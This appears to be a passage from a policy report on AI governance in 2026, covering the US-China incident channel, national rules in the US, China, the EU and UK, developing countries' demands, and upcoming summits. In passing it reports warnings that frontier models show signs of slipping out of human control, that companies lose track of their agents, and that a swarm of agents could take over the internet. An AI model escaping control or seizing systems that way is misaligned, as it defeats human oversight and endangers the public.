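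Two days after the Council met, the White House published the results of Xi Jinping's visit. The United States and China had established a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. They would also call AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

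The White House promised another exchange by November but gave no opening date for the channel. The Korea Times understood the November date to mean the leaders' next meeting, at a summit in Shenzhen. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

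Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But neither has a legal duty to use the channel. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could fail in the same way when relations are at their worst.

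Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi, by contrast, said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The channel suits both leaders because it limits neither country's development of AI.

They went a little further in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the agreement in one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that people would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no major military operation would begin without a person involved.

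The first version could require a person to approve each target that a drone selects, while the second could let AI choose every target once a general has approved an invasion. According to VOA, none of the written statements from the talks included the understanding, so they don't show which version the leaders meant.

At a meeting in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding seems to cover far more weapons, but it is less clear, and a future government could more easily deny or reinterpret it.

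The understanding may still be useful as a starting point for talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. An army with that aim has a reason to remove people from decision-making, whatever its leaders have promised. The understanding also does not cover a company that loses track of its own AI agents.

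The US and China continued to compete throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to that competition.

### The United States

The Trump administration gives three main reasons for rejecting global rules. The first is economic. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle AI, which he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The second is rivalry. Trump said in a speech that whoever leads in AI "wins", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The third is that he thinks the dangers are exaggerated. He has called them a "hoax" and compared them with warnings about climate change, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing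 nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

Kratsios argued more carefully that countries should build their own capacity to understand and use the technology and write their own rules for it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. It is sensible to insist on understanding AI before writing rules for it, and supporters of global action agree. Maria Ressa, who leads the UN's scientific panel with Yoshua Bengio, told UN News in July that the world cannot govern what it cannot understand, but she concluded that no country could deal with AI alone. Kratsios's advice is easiest to follow in the United States, where officials can question the developers directly.

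The administration has also tried to organise an alternative. In June it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September American officials asked the G20 not to create new institutions to govern AI. Stan observes that, without any debate about which rules are good, this would stop other countries from setting up bodies that could write rules later.

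The American government has been much more cautious at home than in these speeches. Kratsios told the Security Council that it was working with leading developers to test new models, and had set up clearinghouses where organisations coordinate fixes for software flaws. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so companies may not feel free to refuse the request for early access.

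Concern about cyberattacks seems to explain most of these measures. The administration first became alarmed over Claude Mythos's hacking skills, and Bessent defends America's lead in AI as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Loss of control seems to have mattered less, though the incident channel with China could carry warnings about it. Under their White House accord, the companies are asked to find and fix safety problems but have no deadline for reporting them.

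Trump's tone had softened slightly by November, but his policy had not changed. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it. VOA reports that he still opposed any "globalist regulation".

Kratsios said in September that the American people's representatives would regulate AI on their behalf, but Congress had not done so by early December. The three main proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside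 companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

State legislatures have moved faster. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws apply to the companies that build most of the world's leading models, so officials in California and New York have more legal power over frontier AI than any UN body. In December 2025, Trump tried to limit that power by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's praise for elected lawmakers.

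### China

China's leaders talk about human control much more than Trump does. Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI alone with Xi's position in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. China also does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

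In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an unusually stark essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that AI which rapidly improves itself could threaten humanity's survival. The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay, though not law, suggests that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, or are at least willing to have officials discuss the risk.

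China also has more binding national rules than the United States. Since August 2023, companies have needed to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. An amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, and the economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation. But "safety" covers more in these rules than in most Western debates. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", so the assessment covers political criticism as well as dangerous instructions.

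China's actions differ from its stated positions mainly in foreign policy. It says it would accept oversight through the UN, yet it had not joined the September call, which asked UN members to explore such oversight. One explanation is that China wants to help design an institution before it endorses one. Another is that its support for oversight commits it to nothing as long as the United States blocks it. Only a change in the US position would make it possible to tell which explanation is right.

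### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive binding law on AI. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

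Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess risks including loss of control and cyberattacks. The Act also classifies software that helps employers hire, manage or dismiss people as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. These rules protect workers from unfair automated decisions but don't help people who lose their jobs to AI.

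In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Most of them had been due to begin in August 2026. The Commission argued that companies could not comply properly while the technical standards were unfinished. Pressure from European industry and the American government also influenced the proposal. Less than a year later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed a call for stronger oversight of AI.

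These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proposal kept the main duties for frontier models and the delay mostly affects uses such as recruitment software. This suggests that the Commission is more worried about dangerous models than about AI in the workplace, or finds it easier to regulate a few foreign developers than thousands of European employers.

Europe has also passed laws that deal with cyberattacks whether or not AI is involved. The Cyber Resilience Act began to apply in part in September 2026, and makers of software and connected devices now have to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The rule applies whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit, regardless of where the model was developed or whether its weights are open.

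Some critics think European leaders should use these powers before asking for new ones. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks existing European law and laws against hacking would be enough to hold developers responsible if governments enforced them. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour. His argument is a good reason not to treat the September call as a substitute for enforcement, but it is less convincing about hacking laws, which generally cover only intentional break-ins.

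### The United Kingdom

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July without much apparent interest in AI. A week later he posted a video captioned "Can AI build a train?", which people in the technology industry mocked. By September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" that could use its relationships with the EU, the United States and China to arrange a worldwide agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that warnings from people who know the technology had made him reconsider, but that he did not want to be a "doom-monger".

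Burnham now wants the G20 to adopt a "pact" on AI at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, near the end of Britain's year as president of the group. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that it should rest on four principles:

- People should stay in control of AI.
- Developers should be open about what their laboratories discover.
- Independent bodies should verify how developers manage risks.
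- Countries should make the most of the technology's benefits.

His team was still working on the principles the weekend before the hearing, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which cited Politico.

According to the same account, Burnham's urgency came partly from a large cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. Officials had already told him about growing threats to encryption. After the attack, a person familiar with the matter said, he felt that things were getting serious, and he asked Britain's AI Security Institute to write to him with its gravest concerns. One attack is poor evidence of how much AI has changed hacking, but a prime minister can't easily ignore a failure in a department that pays benefits to millions of people.

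Of these four powers, only Britain's government has put jobs alongside the other two concerns in its international plans. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that governments must help people manage the disruption to their work, and listed the future of jobs among the subjects for the G20 presidency, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. But none of Burnham's four principles deals directly with jobs.

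Burnham told the committee that November 2027, when the Manchester summit takes place, would be too late to agree on safeguards. Some officials hope to resolve this by working in two stages. Countries would first agree on technical standards, many of which are already being prepared. This stage could produce results before the summit, but it would rely largely on AI companies to oversee the standards themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would follow, which the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist.

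Meanwhile, Britain has been building smaller partnerships. It signed the Paris Declaration, and three days later the Cabinet Office published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance but does not bind either country.

### Countries without frontier companies

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but many now want a say in how AI is governed. In September, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with five in the debate four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of countries outside the main AI powers.

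Their most common demand was to help write the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have a chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI, the strongest legal form anyone proposed in the debate. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said Africa must have a stake in the rules and linked this to the continent's minerals. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made the same link, mentioning cobalt. These countries cannot inspect a laboratory in California, but they can bargain with minerals that the electronics industry needs.

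They also want access to the technology. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable prices, and the Congolese prime minister supported a proposed fund to help poorer countries build skills. Safety rules could conflict with this demand. If the United States and China agreed to restrict open-weight models, they might keep hacking tools from criminals but also deprive a university in Dhaka of the best models it can afford to run.

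Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, raised that problem most clearly. He took the calls to slow down frontier AI seriously, but told the Security Council that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The September call seems to anticipate this worry. It asks for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries, but does not explain how to achieve it.

Nigeria, Argentina and India are closer to Washington's position than to the call's. In a statement read by his deputy, Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, refused to give up the country's technological future to "paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities. The White House is therefore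 less isolated than Gold's headline suggests. Milei resists global rules because he distrusts regulation in general, while Nigeria and India mainly fear missing the benefits of AI.

Few of these leaders said much about unemployment, even though their countries could lose outsourced work and have little power to tax the companies that gain from it. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, was an exception, warning that badly governed AI could displace workers, expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on technology and rules from elsewhere. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "basic society" in which everyone would benefit from AI through services such as health care, housing and social security. South Korea is rich and has large technology companies of its own, so his proposal reflects concern about how the gains are shared as much as about being left out.

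Several governments that signed the September call have done little at home to meet its first request. Australia dropped its plan for mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when its parliamentary session ended. Both proposals ended before the incidents of summer 2026, so these outcomes may not reflect what the two governments think now. However, neither government yet legally requires the tests it is asking companies to accept.

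### Before the Miami summit

G20 leaders will meet at Trump's resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The G20 cannot compel its members to act, but governments often cite its statements when they write their own rules. The United States has asked for no new institutions. Canada said in September that it would argue against this request and for a balance between innovation and public safety. Around the same time, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, warned that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. Stan points out that this warning came through the kind of international body that the United States would rather not add to.

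The summit has no separate session on AI, and enikos.gr reports that the war in Ukraine will probably dominate it. British officials plan to promote Burnham's principles in private meetings and perhaps a speech. Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator at the G20, expects the detailed work to begin only in 2027. Officials usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at their first meetings, in December or January and then in March.

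Trump and Xi also expect to meet in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. They could use it to decide which incidents the channel covers or to put their military understanding in writing.

The other meetings already scheduled are the second UN Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, and the G20 leaders' meeting in Manchester in November. Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet between March and September. If he is right about the timing, this could happen before the G20 leaders meet.
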